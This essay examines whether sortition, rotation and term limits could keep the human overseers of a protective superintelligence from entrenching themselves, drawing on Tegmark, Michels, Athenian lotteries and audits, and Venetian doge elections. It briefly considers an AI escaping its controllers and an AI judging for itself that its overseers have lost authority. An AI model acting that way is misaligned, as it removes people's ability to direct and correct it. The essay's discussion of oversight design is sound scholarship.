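# Sortition, rotation and term limits as safeguards against entrenched AI overseers

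## What is to be prevented, and with what tools?

Sortition, rotation and term limits are rules about who may hold an office and for how long. Sortition chooses office-holders by lottery from a defined pool, as courts do with jurors. Rotation replaces office-holders on a schedule, so that many people serve in turn. A term limit bars a person from an office after a set time or number of terms; the two-term limit on presidents of the United States is probably the most familiar. All three are old. Athens filled most of its offices by lot, generally for a year at a time, and later republics, trade unions and parliaments adopted one or another of these rules, often because they feared that a ruling group would become permanent.

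The same fear applies to an office that does not exist yet, overseer of a protective superintelligence. This would be an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, charged with guarding humanity against catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Even if engineers aligned it, so that it pursued the goals they intended and accepted correction, people would still have to direct it. These overseers, perhaps only a handful, would have authority to instruct, correct, audit or shut down the system. Because the dangers have no end date, there would be no obvious time to close the office. The safeguards are meant to prevent entrenchment, a state in which office-holders can keep their power, or pass it to chosen successors, against the will of those they serve.

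### Who directs the guardian?

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketches twelve futures that might follow the arrival of advanced AI. In the one he calls "protector god", a nearly all-knowing AI that nobody directs looks after humanity in secret. It might avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone takes for luck. In the "enslaved god" future, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. A protective superintelligence with overseers combines the two, since it looks after humanity as in the first future but takes direction from humans as in the second.

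In Tegmark's "enslaved god" scenario, the outcome depends on the humans who control the AI. They could create anything from a world without disease or poverty to a regime in which they live as gods and treat other people as playthings. Tegmark also describes a race between the power the AI offers and the wisdom of the people who use it. Losing that race could mean self-destruction or the AI's escape. But he thinks disaster could come even if the controllers avoid both, because their noble goals might turn into horrible ones "over the course of a few generations". This can happen without a villain taking control at the start, if each generation of controllers differs a little from the last and nobody outside can correct them.

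Tegmark then names four balances the controllers' government would have to strike. A single leader acts efficiently, but power corrupts and succession is risky. Inside the group, power can concentrate through collusion or fragment into bureaucracy. A leadership that is too open lets outside forces, "including the AI", change its values, while one that is too closed fails to learn. Goals can also drift too much or too little. Tegmark ends by calling research into long-lasting governance one of the most urgent challenges for anyone who likes this scenario. He does not propose a scheme there for choosing or replacing the controllers.

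Tegmark's list shows that the old remedies have drawbacks. A lottery opens the leadership to many people, which helps against collusion but hurts if the danger is outside influence. Frequent replacement keeps any one person from becoming a ruler, but it also gives the group's goals more chances to drift. Tegmark's example of durability is the Catholic Church, which he counts as the only organisation to have survived for two millennia. Yet popes appoint the cardinals, and the cardinals elect the next pope, who may serve for life. An institution can last while its leaders choose their own successors, so longevity is poor evidence that a system of government is accountable.

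Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) comes closer to a constitutional specification. He imagines a superintelligent system with authority over one limited domain, such as monitoring risks to human survival, while ordinary governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role, and they must periodically reauthorise the whole arrangement. Rost assumes at least minimal alignment because he regards questions of governance as moot without it. His conditions require the system's mandate to be renewed but don't limit the terms of the people who renew it, so nine overseers could renew it every ten years, hand their seats to their protégés and still meet every condition.

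Designers could try to build an aligned system that refuses to serve a corrupted board. But such a system would have to decide for itself when its overseers had lost their authority, which would move it some way towards the protector god, whom nobody directs. The more faithfully a system obeys its overseers, the more it matters who they are.

### Michels and the drift into oligarchy

The classic argument for expecting even decent overseers to become a closed group comes from Robert Michels (1876–1936), a sociologist who had been an active member of the German Social Democratic Party. He published it in a 1911 book, translated into English as *Political Parties* (1915). The Social Democrats were a good test case because they professed democracy and opposed the old ruling class. If even they had come under the rule of a few, the cause presumably lay in something more general than bad intentions.

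*Oligarchy*, a selection of the central chapters of Michels's book, begins by arguing that ten thousand members cannot meet regularly or settle every dispute together, so they delegate. At first the members control their delegates closely. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect the head of a league, and their negotiator could not open wage talks without a written authority signed by every member. Many early English trade unions appointed delegates by rotation among all the members, or by lot.

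The unions gave up choosing delegates by lot and by rotation. As the duties grew more complicated, a delegate needed some skill in speaking and a good deal of knowledge, and Michels thought it impossible to go on trusting to "blind chance" or alphabetical order. Unions began to examine candidates for secretary in law and letter-writing. The German party opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906, and Michels describes such schools as unintentionally creating an elite within the working class. This history matters for the overseers of a superintelligence because the unions had already used two of the three remedies and, on Michels's account, dropped them because they needed competent delegates.

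Leaders learn by doing the job. A deputy who has worked for years on taxation and foreign policy knows things that members with other occupations cannot learn in a week, so the party cannot easily replace him. Michels considered this indispensability the leader's principal source of power, and he cited leaders who used it deliberately by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian Chamber gave up their seats after a quarrel with the rank and file over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

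Drochon (2020), in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, sorts party leaders' advantages into superior knowledge, control of the means of communication and political skill. Officials saw documents that members did not. They ran the party's newspapers and could travel at the party's expense to put their case to a ready-made audience. Michels adds that they pressed rebellious colleagues to abandon independent journals and write only for the official ones.

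The members mostly let this happen. Michels estimated that a party's enrolled members might number a tenth of its voters, or as few as a thirtieth. Fewer still came to meetings, and about half a dozen people sat on the executive committee. The majority grumbled but was glad that someone else would do the work, and members also went along out of gratitude and habit. The officials lived on party salaries, and Drochon describes how the organisation's survival came to rank above its founding purposes. This is a fair small-scale model of the goal drift that worried Tegmark. It can happen without bad faith, and Drochon notes that Michels credited the leaders with the best intentions.

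Michels summed this up as a law, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", but the evidence does not support one. He relied heavily on a single party, and Drochon reports that the local branch he knew best, in Marburg, was small and full of artisans who may have deferred to university men more than factory workers in Berlin did. Max Weber, his mentor, objected in a letter of December 1910 that power is not always conservative and that the economic interests of leaders and members need not conflict. If most members wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, leaders who quietly dropped the revolution were doing what the members wanted. The political scientist S. M. Lipset, whom Drochon cites with approval, complained that Michels treated any separation between leaders and followers as a defeat for democracy, which assumes his conclusion. May (1965), in *Democracy, Organization,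 Michels*, goes further and reads the book as a favourable account of how organisation and democracy can coexist.

A weaker claim survives these objections. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), though critical of Michels, accepts that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries. That tendency is enough to justify precautions. It may well be stronger among AI overseers than in a party, because Michels's argument rests partly on technical skill, and hardly anyone outside the group would be able to follow the overseers' work. The part of his argument about unwieldy mass membership applies less directly, since the overseers would be few from the beginning.

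### Four channels of entrenchment

"Oligarchy" covers several things that office-holders do, and a rule that stops one may not affect the others. Four are worth separating, and Michels gives an example of each.

1. Capture of selection. Capture means control of an office-holder or body by a private interest, a faction or the party it should supervise. Here the captors control the procedure that fills the seats. In some German localities, socialist leaders nominated one another in turn as delegates to party congresses, and the members often failed to notice.
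2. Long tenure. People stay until the office seems to belong to them. Michels writes that an election held for a definite purpose turns into a "life incumbency".
3. Choice of successors. Office-holders leave, but they decide who follows. German party leaders claimed that constituencies should not nominate parliamentary candidates without the executive's prior approval.
4. Control of staff and agenda. Whoever prepares the papers and frames the questions can steer people who formally outrank them. Michels saw party congresses refer all important matters to committees that met in private, and he saw practised parliamentarians word a motion so as to draw a favourable vote from a hostile majority.

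If a committee of three nominators fills the vacancies on a board of nine overseers, a company that wins over two of the nominators can fill the board with friends. Sortition is a remedy for this first channel. When members are drawn by lot from a pool of ten thousand, the company does not know whom to court, and a faction that makes up a twentieth of the pool can expect about a twentieth of the seats. The protection depends on the quality of the pool, which somebody has to define.

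A term limit deals with the second channel. Suppose an overseer has served for eighteen years, and her colleagues defer to her because only she remembers why the shutdown procedure was designed the way it was. A six-year limit would have made her leave long before she became indispensable, but it would not have stopped her from installing her deputy in the empty seat.

Rotation can close that third channel, the incumbent's choice of successor, if a rule fixes the order. In a union that goes through its membership alphabetically, Carter follows Baker whether or not Baker approves of him. The tools overlap, since rotation also shortens tenure and a lottery also prevents incumbents from choosing their successors. Rotation disperses power only if the list includes many people outside the ruling group. The German leaders who took turns as congress delegates rotated only among themselves, and this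 helped keep their circle closed by sparing them competition with one another.

None of the three tools targets the fourth channel. A board could draw all nine members afresh by lot every year, allow no second terms, and still have a permanent secretary who has been there for fifteen years. If the secretary writes the briefings, decides which of the system's reports the members see and drafts the motions, the secretary may run the board even though it has obeyed every rule. Fast turnover probably makes this worse, since by Michels's own reasoning the experienced person becomes harder to do without as everyone else's experience shrinks. With a superintelligence, the system itself might prepare the briefings, and the overseers would then depend on it for their information.

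### Why capture could be final

Michels believed that no particular oligarchy lasts forever. He compared democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal. New accusers denounce the old leaders, win, become a ruling group themselves and then face new opponents. He thought this cycle was cruel and probably endless. Drochon finds two "palliatives" in the closing pages of Michels's book, wider education and competition between oligarchies. Both depend on people outside the ruling group still having some power over it. A party needs dues and votes. Even a dictator eventually dies, and until then he needs soldiers who obey and clerks who turn up for work.

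A captured group of overseers might need much less from other people, because the AI is assumed to be able to watch, predict and persuade better than any human organisation. In another of Tegmark's futures, the "benevolent dictator", everyone wears a bracelet through which the ruling AI can monitor, punish, sedate or execute them. Humans who controlled such an AI could make people wear the same bracelets.

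The protective mandate makes this worse. A guardian against catastrophe would plausibly have orders to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival to it, so its ordinary duties would include suppressing the competition that Michels counted as a palliative. Overseers could also use the mandate as an excuse to describe their critics as a danger to humanity and instruct the system accordingly, much as German socialists defended a powerful central executive as a barrier against newcomers with unsound theories.

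The Roman dictatorship, which Rost uses as a precedent for power that accepts correction, shows that a time limit normally depends on other restraints. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing order. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, his community's expectation that he would step down, and the real consequences he faced if he did not. Rost worries about a superintelligence outgrowing these restraints. Human overseers with an obedient superintelligence would outgrow them just as surely, and they might then hold their goals fixed for far longer than any dynasty has, a possibility that Finnveden explores in *AGI and Lock-in*.

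Michels remarked that laws passed to restrain leaders gradually weaken. In a political party, this happens slowly enough to leave members time to revolt again. But if overseers evaded their term limit even once while they controlled the AI system, the limit might never constrain them again.

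## How did Athens combine the lot, short terms and audits?

Fourth-century Athens combined its lotteries and one-year terms with a rule that generally barred a man from holding the same post again. It also examined each man before he took office and audited him when he left. *The Athenian Constitution*, attributed to Aristotle but possibly written by a pupil, gives the fullest account, and its second half describes the offices one by one.

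Greeks already saw these rules as belonging together. In *Greeks Drawing Lots*, Malkin and Blok (2024) quote a speech in Herodotus that praises popular rule for filling offices by lot, holding power accountable and deliberating in public. They add that no surviving source explains why Greek cities began to choose officials by lot. Fear of a permanent ruling group is a plausible reason, but that is an inference from how the system worked.

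### One official's year

Athens had ten City Commissioners, five in the city and five in its port, Piraeus. They stopped people from building out over the streets, kept sewage collectors from dumping their loads near the walls and had public slaves remove the bodies of people who died in the street. A sensible newcomer could probably learn the job in a few weeks.

Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not hold office. A citizen needed two citizen parents, and when he turned eighteen the members of his deme, a village or city district, voted on his age and birth. Magistrates had to be over thirty (Hansen, 1980, *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*). An old law also excluded the poorest of the four property classes, but by Aristotle's time it had no practical effect, because no candidate who was asked his class would name the lowest one. The draw apparently included only men who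 wanted to take part (Demont, 2010, *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*). The public arbitrators were an exception, because every citizen had to serve as one in his sixtieth year or lose his civil rights.

The Athenians drew lots with an allotment machine called a kleroterion. Archaeologists have reconstructed it from stone remains of about 164 BC, though the fourth-century machines were probably wooden. The machine was a slab with columns of slots and a tube down one side. Each candidate handed in a ticket with his name, his father's name and his deme, and an attendant put the tickets in the slots. The presiding magistrate poured a mixture of black and white dice into the tube and let them out one at a time. Each die decided one horizontal row, with white selecting everyone in it and black dismissing them all.

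Aristotle describes the selection of jurors in the most detail. If a hundred men filled twenty rows of five and the court needed forty, the magistrate put eight white dice and twelve black ones into the machine, so each man had a 40% chance and nobody could tell beforehand which rows would be chosen. The attendants who hung the tickets might have cheated, so the magistrate chose them by lot as well. How the Athenians adapted the machine for a board of magistrates is less certain. With ten columns, one for each of the ten citizen tribes, a single white die would have picked one man from every tribe.

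The new commissioner then faced the dokimasia, an entry examination. Aristotle records the questions for the nine archons, who were senior magistrates. Each candidate was asked who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tomb was, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had served on the required military expeditions. None of these questions tested his knowledge of the job. The examiner also asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. Archons went before both the Council and a court, while other magistrates went only before a court. All the jurors had to vote even if no accuser came forward, because an unprincipled candidate might have got rid of his accusers.

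A typical magistrate served for a year with nine colleagues. The Athenian year had ten periods called prytanies, each lasting 35 or 36 days. Once in every prytany the Assembly, a mass meeting open to all citizens, voted on whether the magistrates were doing their work properly. The Council of Five Hundred also drew ten of its members by lot to audit the magistrates' accounts every prytany. The Council prepared the Assembly's business and supervised most of the other boards. Any citizen could report a magistrate to it for breaking the law.

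When the year ended, the commissioner underwent the euthyna, or closing audit. A separate board of ten Auditors, also chosen by lot, checked his accounts and brought him before a court. If the jurors convicted him of embezzlement or bribery, he repaid ten times the sum. For unfair dealing he repaid the sum itself, or double if he was late. After the court had cleared him, any citizen still had three days to submit a charge and a proposed penalty on a whitened tablet to the examiner for the commissioner's tribe, who sat in public during market hours. The commissioner could not hold the same post again, but he could enter a later draw for a different board.

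These procedures depended on the courts, which usually had about five hundred jurors. The city drew the jurors on the day of the trial from some 6,000 citizens enrolled for the year. An official who wanted to bribe his way through the audit would have had to bribe several hundred men without knowing before that day who they were.

### How people got round the lottery

Aristotle records two occasions on which Athens had to change its arrangements. The first came after the demes, which were small communities, sold posts that the city had shared out among them. He does not explain how, but a deme with a guaranteed seat could presumably arrange for the buyer to be the only candidate. Athens moved the draw for these posts to the much larger tribes and left the demes only the Council seats and the dockyard guard posts.

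The remaining deme seats may have stayed vulnerable. *From the Whole Citizen Body* (Taylor 2007) mentions a charge by the orator Aeschines that Demosthenes had bribed members of his deme not to stand for the Council, so that the lot would fall on him. Aeschines was a bitter rival and may have made it up, but such bribery would have let someone defeat the lottery by shrinking the pool of candidates, without touching the machine.

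In the other case, Athens took a decision away from a body it had chosen by lot. The Council used to judge the plans for public buildings and the contract for making the robe of Athena. It gained a reputation for favouritism, and Athens gave the work to a jury drawn by lot in the law courts. Time explains this change better than size does. Aristotle says elsewhere that small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones, but most courts had about as many members as the Council, so size probably can't explain it. A contractor had a whole year to get to know the councillors, but could not know who would be on the jury until shortly before it met. A company that wanted to influence the overseers of a superintelligence would have the same advantage with a standing panel, even a randomly chosen one, because it would have a fixed list of people to win over.

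### The arithmetic of rotation

The Council had 500 seats, its members served for a year, and no man could serve more than twice. Over the long run, at least half the seats therefore had to go to men who had never served before, which meant an average of at least 250 new councillors a year.

The post of chairman raises this minimum. The fifty councillors from each tribe took turns as the presiding committee, for one prytany each, and drew lots every day to choose a chairman from among themselves. He kept the public seal and the keys to the sanctuaries that held the city's treasure and records for a night and a day, and could not hold the post again. The ten prytanies came to (4 × 36) + (6 × 35) = 354 days, so the city needed 354 chairmen a year. If the ban was for life, as the wording suggests, at least 354 men a year must have been new to the Council. That left at most 146 of the 500 places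 for men returning for a second year, so at most about two councillors in five ever returned.

By a rough calculation, a large minority of the male citizens who lived to middle age would have sat on the Council, which ran the city's daily business, and most of those would have held its seal for a day. World History Encyclopedia's *Athenian Democracy* gives a range of 30,000 to 60,000 male citizens over the fifth and fourth centuries, and Demont treats 30,000 as the minimum. If two-thirds of 30,000 citizens were over thirty, and a man of thirty could expect to live another twenty-five years, then about 800 men reached thirty each year, and the Council would have taken at least 44% of them at some point in their lives. With 60,000 citizens, the minimum would be 22%.

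Aristotle says Athens also had about 700 magistrates at home in the fifth century. The historian A. H. M. Jones thought this impossible and estimated 350 for the later fourth century, mainly by counting the offices that Aristotle describes. Hansen defends the higher figure for both centuries. He gets at most 329 from Aristotle's list, excluding the Council, but finds at least ninety more magistrates in inscriptions and other texts. If he is right, Athens filled about 1,200 posts a year, including the Council and the elected posts, or one for every twenty-five citizens in a population of 30,000. It also had to pay people to take part. Councillors received five obols a day, and the city began paying for Assembly attendance after people failed to come without pay.

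A board of nine overseers with one-year terms would need only nine new members a year. A modern state could easily find that many people, but would have more trouble finding ones who could do the work.

### Offices too technical for the lot

The best-known objection to the Athenian system compares officials to ship's pilots. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, Socrates' accuser says he taught his companions that it was foolish to appoint officials by lot when no one would choose a pilot, a builder or a flautist that way, even though their mistakes do far less harm than mistakes in government. The comparison doesn't require a low opinion of ordinary people, because it depends only on a pilot knowing things that the passengers do not.

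Another ancient argument against the lot, which the sortition blog Equality by Lot (2014) reproduces, is that every city contains enemies of the people, who will destroy the people's power if the lot falls on them. The ancient writer wanted the people to elect men who were well disposed towards them.

Athens partly accepted the argument about skill. It elected all its military officers, the Military Treasurer, the Superintendent of Springs, and the commissioners of the theoric fund, which paid for public entertainments. The Assembly also elected expert master-builders for its warships, and they worked under the supervision of ten members of the Council, which was chosen by lot. Demont quotes the principle from Aristotle's *Politics* that democracies fill all offices by lot except those that require experience and skill.

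For the remaining offices, defenders of the lot had two main replies. One was that every citizen had at least some competence in public affairs, an assumption that Plato's Socrates attributes to the Athenians in the *Protagoras*. The other, which Demont emphasizes more, was that the people ruled collectively and no single official did. He cites Hansen's version of the nautical image, in which the Athenians drew lots so that the ship of state would have no captain. This reply is persuasive for the City Commissioners, who each had nine colleagues, a one-year term and an audit to come. These restraints also limited what an enemy of the people could do if he was chosen by lot. The reply is much less persuasive for a fleet in battle, which needs a captain, and the Athenians elected theirs.

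Election did not guarantee expertise. Elsewhere in the *Memorabilia*, Xenophon describes a veteran, Nicomachides, showing his scars and complaining that the voters chose Antisthenes as general instead of him, though he says Antisthenes understands nothing but making money. Socrates replies that skill with money might recommend Antisthenes if he can keep the men supplied. They disagree about what skill a general needs, and a modern committee defining technical competence for AI overseers would probably disagree about the skills they need too.

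Election also brought back the problem of long tenure. Military officers could serve any number of times, and Pericles won re-election as general fifteen times. Thucydides thought Athens in his day was a democracy in name but was really in the power of one exceptional man. By Aristotle's time the Assembly voted in every prytany on whether the generals were doing their duty. A general who lost the vote stood trial and resumed his command if acquitted. So Athens gave up term limits where it most needed experience, but kept the power to remove a general during his year in office. It did not try a lottery among people who had passed a test of competence, a modern attempt to avoid choosing between competence and random selection.

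### Did the lot spread offices more widely?

Taylor checked whether elections and lotteries produced different kinds of officials. Athenians identified themselves by deme, so a list of treasurers on an inscription also shows where their families came from. She counted the officials from demes in the city or within about two hours' walk of it. These demes had roughly a quarter of the Council seats, and the number of seats reflected population, so she expected about a quarter of the officials to come from them.

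| Group | Method | From city demes | Expected | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Election | 41 of 111 | 27.9 | 8.19 |
| Council secretaries before 363 BC | Election | 24 of 63 | 15.9 | 5.60 |
| Candidates for ostracism (banishment by vote) | Vote | 47 of 102 | 25.7 | 23.72 |
| Treasurers | Lot | 67 of 250 | 62.9 | 0.36 |
| Council secretaries after 363 BC | Lot | 5 of 32 | 8.1 | 1.54 |
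| Jurors | Lot | 17 of 73 | 18.4 | 0.13 |

The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the observed and expected numbers. For generals it is (41 − 27.92)² / 27.92 + (70 − 83.08)² / 83.08 = 8.19, where the second term covers the rest of Attica, the territory of Athens. If the method of selection made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance 5% of the time. The statistic is above 3.84 for all three groups chosen by vote and for none of the groups chosen by lot.

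Generals and treasurers both tended to be rich, so wealth alone does not explain the difference between them. Generals could serve repeatedly and treasurers could not, which may have made the generalship more attractive to ambitious men from the city.

The secretaries come closer to a natural experiment, since Athens switched the office from election to the lot in the 360s. The city demes' share then fell from 38% to 16%. The later sample has only 32 secretaries, so its low chi-square means little by itself. Even if the city demes had kept their 38%, or 12 secretaries, the result would have fallen short of 3.84, the 5% threshold. Comparing the two periods directly is a better test, and it shows a fall that is significant at the 5% level. But the reform also lengthened the term from one prytany to a year and opened the post to citizens outside the Council, so the lot may not explain the whole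 fall.

The result for generals is less secure than it looks. *Political Activity and the Organization of Attica in the Fourth Century B.C.* (Hansen 1983) reports that only 23% of 53 fourth-century generals came from the city region, against 47% from the coast and 30% from inland. Hansen's regions may not match Taylor's list of demes exactly, but the city's advantage may have been mainly in the fifth century, where much of Taylor's evidence comes from.

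Elections favoured the rich. Taylor found that 61% of 631 known elections produced officials wealthy enough to pay for liturgies, the public services that Athens required rich men to fund. She found very little evidence of electoral bribery, and thinks a more likely explanation is that city residents voted in greater numbers or that the city's wealthy men were keener to stand. An elite can therefore win most elected posts without cheating. The lot made this harder, but had no effect on informal influence, because a good speaker could sway the Assembly without holding office.

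### Who kept the papers?

Athens guarded against the kind of control over agendas that Michels saw in party officials, partly by rotating the people who set them. The presiding committee, fifty councillors from one tribe, drew up the programme for the Council and the Assembly. After 35 or 36 days another tribe's fifty councillors replaced them, in an order decided by lot. For each meeting, the day's chairman drew nine presidents by lot, one from each of the other tribes, and they ran the meeting instead of the committee, putting questions to the vote and announcing the results. This made it hard for a faction to plan to control both the programme and the chair.

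Athens came to use the lot even for its archives, which needed more continuity. The secretary whose office Taylor studied had charge of all public documents. Aristotle writes that Athens used to elect its most distinguished and trustworthy men to this post, but that in his day the secretary was chosen by lot. A second secretary, also chosen by lot, checked the copies of the laws. The Assembly did elect one clerk, whose only duty was to read documents aloud.

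Some of the staff below the magistrates did not rotate. When payments on public leases and contracts fell due, a public clerk took the right list from its pigeon-hole and handed it to the Receivers, a board of ten chosen by lot each year. He kept the other lists apart so that nobody could strike off a debt before it was paid. The City Commissioners and the road commissioners used public slaves, who had no term of office, for physical work. Hansen leaves most secretaries and under-secretaries out of his count of magistrates because they did not meet the legal definition, so the rules limiting magistrates did not automatically cover them. A new official who wanted to know how things had worked the year before would probably have asked one of these people.

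Aristotle does not mention a clerk or slave who came to dominate his board, but he was listing duties and would probably not have mentioned one. Public slaves could not stand for office or speak in the Assembly, which limited what they could do with their knowledge. The work was also easy to check. The Receivers struck off each payment in front of the Council, and the next day they read out how they had divided the money and asked whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing. A councillor new to the accounts could follow this. Overseers who depended on a superintelligence for their briefings might have no similar way to tell whether something was missing.

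## Did lotteries in Venice and Florence keep families from taking over?

Athens drew its officials by lot from a pool open to most of its male citizens. The Italian republics that adopted lotteries in the Middle Ages used narrower pools, and their leading families had a lot of influence over who was included. Venice combined lotteries with votes to elect its head of state, the doge, who served for life. It used this procedure from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, and no family gained lasting control of the office during that time. Florence began drawing its highest officials from bags of names in 1328 and was still doing so a little over a century later, when the Medici family dominated the city.

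### Ten rounds to choose a doge

The electors came from the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs that began with 480 members and grew to more than two thousand. Only members aged thirty or over took part. The Venetians repeatedly cut a committee down by lot and then had the remaining men elect a larger one.

| Round | Method | Size of resulting group | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
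| 1 | Lot from the Great Council | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot from the 30 | 9 | – |
| 3 | Vote by the 9 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot from the 40 | 12 | – |
| 5 | Vote by the 12 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot from the 25 | 9 | – |
| 7 | Vote by the 9 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot from the 45 | 11 | – |
| 9 | Vote by the 11 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote by the 41 | 1 (the doge) | 25 of 41 |

*How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) describes two further rules: no family could have more than one member on any committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. The 25 men who approved a new doge therefore had to come from 25 different families, none of them his own. This requirement, which did not involve chance, may have done as much as the lotteries to stop a single family from taking over.

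*Electing the Doge of Venice*, by the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann, traces the procedure back to simpler ones. In 1178 the voters elected four men, who elected forty, who elected the doge. The forty split evenly in 1229, so the Venetians settled that election by lot and added a forty-first elector. History Walks Venice's *Doge* dates the minimum age and the requirement of 25 votes to 1328, so the table may describe a slightly later procedure than the one Venice adopted in 1268.

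As with Athenian juries, the lots made it hard to know whom to bribe, and each new lottery could remove men a candidate had already paid. The lots also gave small factions a chance. A group with a quarter of the Great Council would lose any straight vote there, but it might by luck get five of the nine places in round two.

The supermajority rules kept minorities from being ignored without letting them overrule the largest faction. When a nominee needed seven approvals out of nine, any three electors could block him, so a majority of six had to bargain with the other three. Mowbray and Gollmann noticed that the threshold in every round except the last was three-quarters of the committee, rounded up. With committees of these sizes, even four smaller factions acting together could not outvote the largest one.

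Molinari separates the two effects with a model of an assembly that contains two factions. If neither has enough votes to win, they negotiate, and each gets its candidate with a probability equal to its share of the seats. Suppose the whole assembly votes and the winner needs four-fifths. A faction with 19% of the members gets nothing, while one with 21% can block the majority and has a 21% chance of getting its candidate. Bribery is therefore tempting near the threshold, where a few bought votes can greatly improve a faction's chances. A lottery makes this change more gradual, so each extra supporter raises the faction's chances only a little.

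She also proves that when an assembly draws an electoral college by lot, a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly. Raising the college's voting threshold brings the chance closer to that share, and requiring unanimity makes the two equal. Smaller colleges help very small minorities, but their effect on larger minorities depends on the threshold. By her measure, Venice was fairly generous to minorities, but the majority still had better odds.

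The last threshold may also have helped prevent voting cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, show that the supermajority required to elect the doge agrees with a modern formula that avoids such cycles and produces a unique winner, provided that voters' preferences meet certain conditions. The Venetians could not have known this formula.

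### What could a minority faction expect?

Mowbray and Gollmann calculated the odds for a whole ducal election. They assumed two factions, each with one candidate and members who never change sides. A faction with enough votes on a committee to approve nominees fills the next committee with its own people. If neither has enough, the two factions divide the new seats in proportion to the seats they hold. The final 41 decide by simple majority. The model leaves out the ban on relatives because the sizes of the families are unknown.

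Under these assumptions, a faction of at least 43 men cannot lose once it holds seven of the nine places left after round two. Those seven can elect forty allies, so any twelve drawn from the forty will also be allies. The faction has difficulty only if it is too small to fill the committee of 45. With 43 members it would have to admit two outsiders, but the next lottery picks eleven men, at least nine of whom must be allies, and nine approvals are enough.

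The factions have to bargain if the smaller one gets between three and six of the nine places. For *n* electors and a minority of *f* members, where *f* is at least 43, the probability is

P(bargain) = Σ C(f, i) × C(n − f, 9 − i) / C(n, 9), summed over i = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. With 480 electors, a bargain becomes more likely than not once the minority reaches 138 members, or about 29%. Either side could then stall the election indefinitely, though no ducal election stalled.

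A faction with 25% of a large electorate falls a little short of that. The table shows its chance of each result in the second lottery and its chance of then winning the election, using the probabilities Mowbray and Gollmann derived for the later rounds.

| Places among the nine | Chance of this draw | Chance of then winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 60.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 23.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 39% |
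| 5 | 3.9% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 80% |
| 7 to 9 | 0.1% | 100% |

Multiplying across the rows and adding up the results gives the faction a 12.3% chance of choosing the doge. The four middle rows add up to a 39.8% chance of forcing a bargain. If the nine men had elected the doge by majority vote, the faction would have needed five places and had about a 5% chance of winning, so the supermajorities and later lotteries more than doubled its chance.

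Whether that is good depends on who belongs to the faction. Mowbray and Gollmann also ask how many electors an attacker must corrupt to get a given chance of success. They compare Venice with a simple majority vote and with a random ballot, in which every elector puts a name in an urn and a single slip decides the winner. Randomness makes a small conspiracy more likely to succeed, but a large one less certain of success. An attacker who would settle for a 10% chance needs to corrupt 10% of the electors under a random ballot, about 23% in Venice and about half under simple majority. An attacker who wants a 90% chance needs 90% under a random ballot, 77% in Venice and still only about half under simple majority.

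This is a serious drawback for an office where one success would be enough. A faction that kept a quarter of the electors, and so a 12.3% chance of winning each election, would be more likely than not to win at least one of six. Venice could accept this risk because strict laws limited what a doge could do and prevented him from profiting financially. He even had to pay some state expenses himself. For the overseers of a superintelligence, there is more reason to prefer a system in which a minority cannot win, although it offers no protection if the majority is corrupt.

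The procedure probably also encouraged broad alliances. If a winning doge divided a fixed reward among his supporters, each supporter's expected share would have been largest in a faction of 357 out of 480, or about three-quarters of the electorate. Under simple majority, the best size is just over half, because each additional member reduces everyone's share without making victory more likely. In a random ballot, each supporter's expected share increases as the faction gets smaller.

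Much of the complexity was mathematically unnecessary. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-round version whose win probabilities differ from the original's by less than 0.001. They suspect that the long ritual was "security theatre" that let the oligarchs show one another that they took the election seriously and would accept the result. That may have been useful, since many Italian cities had suffered from losers who refused to accept defeat.

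### The boy who drew the lots

All of these probabilities assume a fair draw. At first an oligarch drew the lots, which gave someone with a stake in the result a chance to cheat. From 1328 a boy, called the *balotino*, drew them instead. On the day of the election, the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed at St Mark's Basilica, then picked the first boy he saw.

Mowbray and Gollmann think the choice of the boy was the easiest point to attack. Everyone knew where and when the councillor would come out, so a faction could have trained a boy to favour it and sent him to the right spot. They suggest that several oligarchs should have chosen the place at the last minute, and that anyone should have been able to object to the boy. They report no case of a faction trying this. A modern designer could combine numbers from several independent sources, and the result would be random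 if at least one source was.

The voting rounds were open to manipulation too. In the election of 1423, Francesco Foscari went from 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. His opponents claimed that his supporters had been voting for a man nobody wanted, which drew other electors towards Foscari, and had then all switched to Foscari at once. The trick seems to have depended on considering the candidates one after another. The Venetians later began voting on all of them at the same time, which made tactical voting unnecessary.

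### Who became doge?

The 75 doges elected under this procedure had 44 surnames between them. Even if each of the 206 families in the Great Council in the late thirteenth century had had an equal chance every time, 75 elections would have produced only about 63 surnames. Bigger families had more candidates, which explains some of the gap. Still, thirteen of the 24 families that Venetians traditionally regarded as the city's founders supplied over a third of the doges.

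The pool of eligible families mattered more than the lottery. In 1297 Venice made it much harder for new families to gain the right to sit on the Great Council. More than 300 still got in over the next five centuries, but 70 of the 75 doges came from families that already had a seat in 1297, even though over a fifth of those older families had died out by 1400.

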